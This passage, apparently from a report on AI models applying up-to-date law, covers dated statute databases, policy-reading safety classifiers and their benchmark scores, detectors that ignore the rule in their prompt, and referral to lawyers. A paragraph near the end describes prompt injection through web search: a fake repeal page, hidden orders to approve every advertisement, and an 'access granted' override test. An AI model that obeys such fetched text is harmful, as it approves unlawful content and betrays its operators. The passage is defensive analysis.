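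*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) adds that a database should be able to report that no version was in force on a given date, instead of returning the current text by default. It should also store old versions or compute them by fixed rules, rather than have a model reconstruct them from amendments.

This scheme works less well for court decisions. A version of a statute ends on a definite day, but a later court may overrule part of a decision, or leave it standing and ignore it. Besides dates, the database needs links between decisions, and some questions will remain open even with perfect links. In Drozdov and colleagues' test, models passed only 18% of the questions about whether courts agreed with one another.

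### Classifiers that read a written policy

Some developers already supply rules at run time, though usually their own rather than the law. Older safety classifiers, such as Llama Guard 3, learned a fixed set of categories in training. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that take a policy and the content to be classified, write out their reasoning and then give a label. A platform can change the policy without retraining the model. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI recommends the approach for subtle subjects, for risks with few labelled examples, and for cases where quality matters more than speed.

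OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models applied several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if the labels for all the policies were right. The larger model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 Thinking 43.2%. On an older set of moderation examples, with less strict scoring, the larger model had an F1 score of 82.9%. OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

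These models work best with short policies. The tutorial *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard* recommends 400 to 600 tokens, or about a page, although the models can handle around 10,000. Its template has definitions, lists of violations and acceptable content, and a few examples. The author of such a policy can define every term and leave out anything that causes problems.

Nobody can fit everything needed to apply a statute on one page. The German offence of incitement to hatred takes up only a few lines, but the courts' understanding of "public peace" is set out in decisions and commentaries that are too long to fit. A developer could summarise the offence on one page, but the classifier would then follow the summary, including its mistakes.

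Statutes also contain exceptions and conditions, which make policies much harder to apply. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,000 conversations with three policies. The first has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, and the third expresses similar rules through invented concepts that the model has to learn from the policy. The table shows how often a model named exactly the rules that the conversation broke.

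| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

Exact match is a strict standard, because a typical conversation broke about six rules. Still, gpt-oss-safeguard's fall from 38.6% to 2.0% is a serious problem for anyone who wants to give it a statute. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and arranged the relevant parts of the policy beforehand, much as a rule tree does. GPT-5.5 did far better with the whole policy. A common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, while overlooking facts that ruled it out.

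### Ignoring the rule in the prompt

A classifier can also appear to follow a rule without using it. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) deleted the rule or swapped it for an unrelated one. The accuracy of the fast detectors they tested did not change, because the detectors were reacting to cases that sounded like violations.

To rule out such shortcuts, Sadhu and colleagues wrote sets of two rules and two cases in which each case broke one rule and complied with the other, so a detector that ignored the rule couldn't get all four combinations right. For example, one rule might require a company to delete data within 90 days, and the other to keep it for at least a year. Keeping data for 400 days breaks the first rule, and deleting it after 60 days breaks the second.

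The fast detectors scored at or barely above chance. One of them, a guard called LPG, located the relevant clause more than 90% of the time, but when that clause was replaced with one that allowed the conduct, LPG changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases. A citation is therefore weak evidence that the cited text determined the answer. An ordinary language model got all four combinations right in 74% of 40 sets when it could reason step by step, and in none when it had to answer immediately.

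*LPG* (2026), which introduced this guard, reports a similar test of other models. The test removed only the rule that a conversation had broken, so the verdict should have changed to "safe". It did so 82% of the time for a small model with reasoning, 64% for a similar model without it, and 36% for a specialised guard. A developer who relies on retrieval should run this kind of test with amended statutes, because supplying a newer version won't help if the model ignores the text in its prompt.

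### What retrieval costs

Looking up the law takes time and money. In Drozdov and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $3 per question and GPT-5.5 about $7, and some runs lasted close to an hour. Checking one known provision is much cheaper. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its slower reasoning model should assess, and the model sometimes assesses that content after it has appeared. A delayed check is of little use when an agent is about to send money. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has a separate, faster check on what an agent may do and that cut the average time spent reviewing a task from 4.8 to 1.3 seconds.

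Cymbler and colleagues found that a model gave worse answers when it was given the whole of a long article than when it was given relevant extracts. But an extract can leave out the sentence that decides the case, such as the one excluding advertisements from the Fair Housing Act's exemption for small owners.

The model's answer also depends on whoever maintains the source. Germany has no official, machine-readable archive of past versions of its statutes, so Prior and colleagues used buzer.de, a private website. If a site like this records a wrong date, every model that uses it can repeat the mistake.

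Open web search also lets people deceive the model deliberately. A landlord who wants a forbidden advertisement could publish a page announcing that California had repealed its voucher rule, and give the model the link. A page can also contain hidden instructions, such as an order to approve every advertisement. OpenAI's tests of its two gpt-oss-safeguard models give indirect evidence of how models handle such tricks. In one test, a user tried to get the model to write "access granted" against the system message. The larger model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%. OpenAI does not intend these models for chat, and it did not test them on web pages.

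It is safest to fetch law only from a fixed list of official databases. The model should also treat what it fetches as evidence of what the law is, never as an instruction about what to do next. This protects against invented pages, but it leaves the model without help in countries that publish little law online.

### Knowing when to look

A model that searched for law before every reply would be slow and expensive, and most requests raise no legal question. Suppose 20 requests in 1,000 do. A model that looks up the law for 90% of those, and needlessly for 5% of the rest, makes 67 searches instead of 1,000 and misses two of the 20. To recognize which requests need a search, the model needs some legal knowledge from training. It must know that housing advertisements are regulated and that the rules vary by state, but it doesn't have to remember California's current list of protected characteristics.

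The model must also search when its memory may be unreliable. In Prior and colleagues' web-search test, ChatGPT-5.1 chose whether to search, and its accuracy rose by only seven points. The reported scores do not separate failures to search from searches that found the wrong text. A developer could reduce failures to search by instructing the model to look up any deadline, threshold or official list before relying on it.

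Developers can also train models to look up the current text. Fan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter model to search the web and a local database of dated Chinese statutes. It averaged 55.9 across seven legal tasks, compared with 50.6 for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. When reciting statutes, it scored 97 for similarity to the official text, compared with 63. Much of that second gap must come from the database, which the other models lacked. But training a model to search has an advantage over training it on the law itself, because searching remains useful after the statute changes.

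### Referring doubtful cases to a lawyer

When the search finds no clear answer, the model can pass the question to a person. Drozdov and colleagues advise having a licensed lawyer review an agent's legal work before anyone relies on it, and the tutorial on gpt-oss-safeguard recommends manual review where a policy is ambiguous.

Referral helps only if the model refers the cases it would get wrong. With dated statutes, ChatGPT-5.2 declined to answer 15 of Prior and colleagues' 113 questions about older law and reached the right conclusion on 82. If a lawyer had taken those 15, the model would have been right on 84% of the remaining questions, compared with 73% of all 113. But it would still have answered 16 questions wrongly without referring them. Drozdov and colleagues did not measure whether their agents deferred in the right cases, and list this as future work.

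The lawyer must know the law of the relevant jurisdiction and needs the facts, the text the model found, its date, and the point in doubt. With only a bare question, the lawyer would have to repeat the search. If the model sends a finished answer, a busy lawyer may approve it without checking because it reads well. The model could instead send the competing readings with the sources for each, and leave the conclusion for the lawyer to write.

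The number of available lawyers limits how often a model can refer requests to them. If a service handles a million requests a day and refers one in a thousand, and each referral takes 15 minutes, it needs 250 hours of work a day, or about 31 full-time lawyers. A bank might pay for that on a narrow range of questions, but a general chatbot can usually only suggest that the user consult a lawyer, which many users can't afford.

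The model also needs a rule for what to do while it waits. It could give the landlord an advertisement without the doubtful words and explain why it left them out. An agent could save a draft instead of publishing it. For a tenant whose deadline is tonight, waiting for a lawyer may be worse than getting an uncertain answer. The model could suggest a step that is valid under either reading, such as sending both an email and a signed letter.
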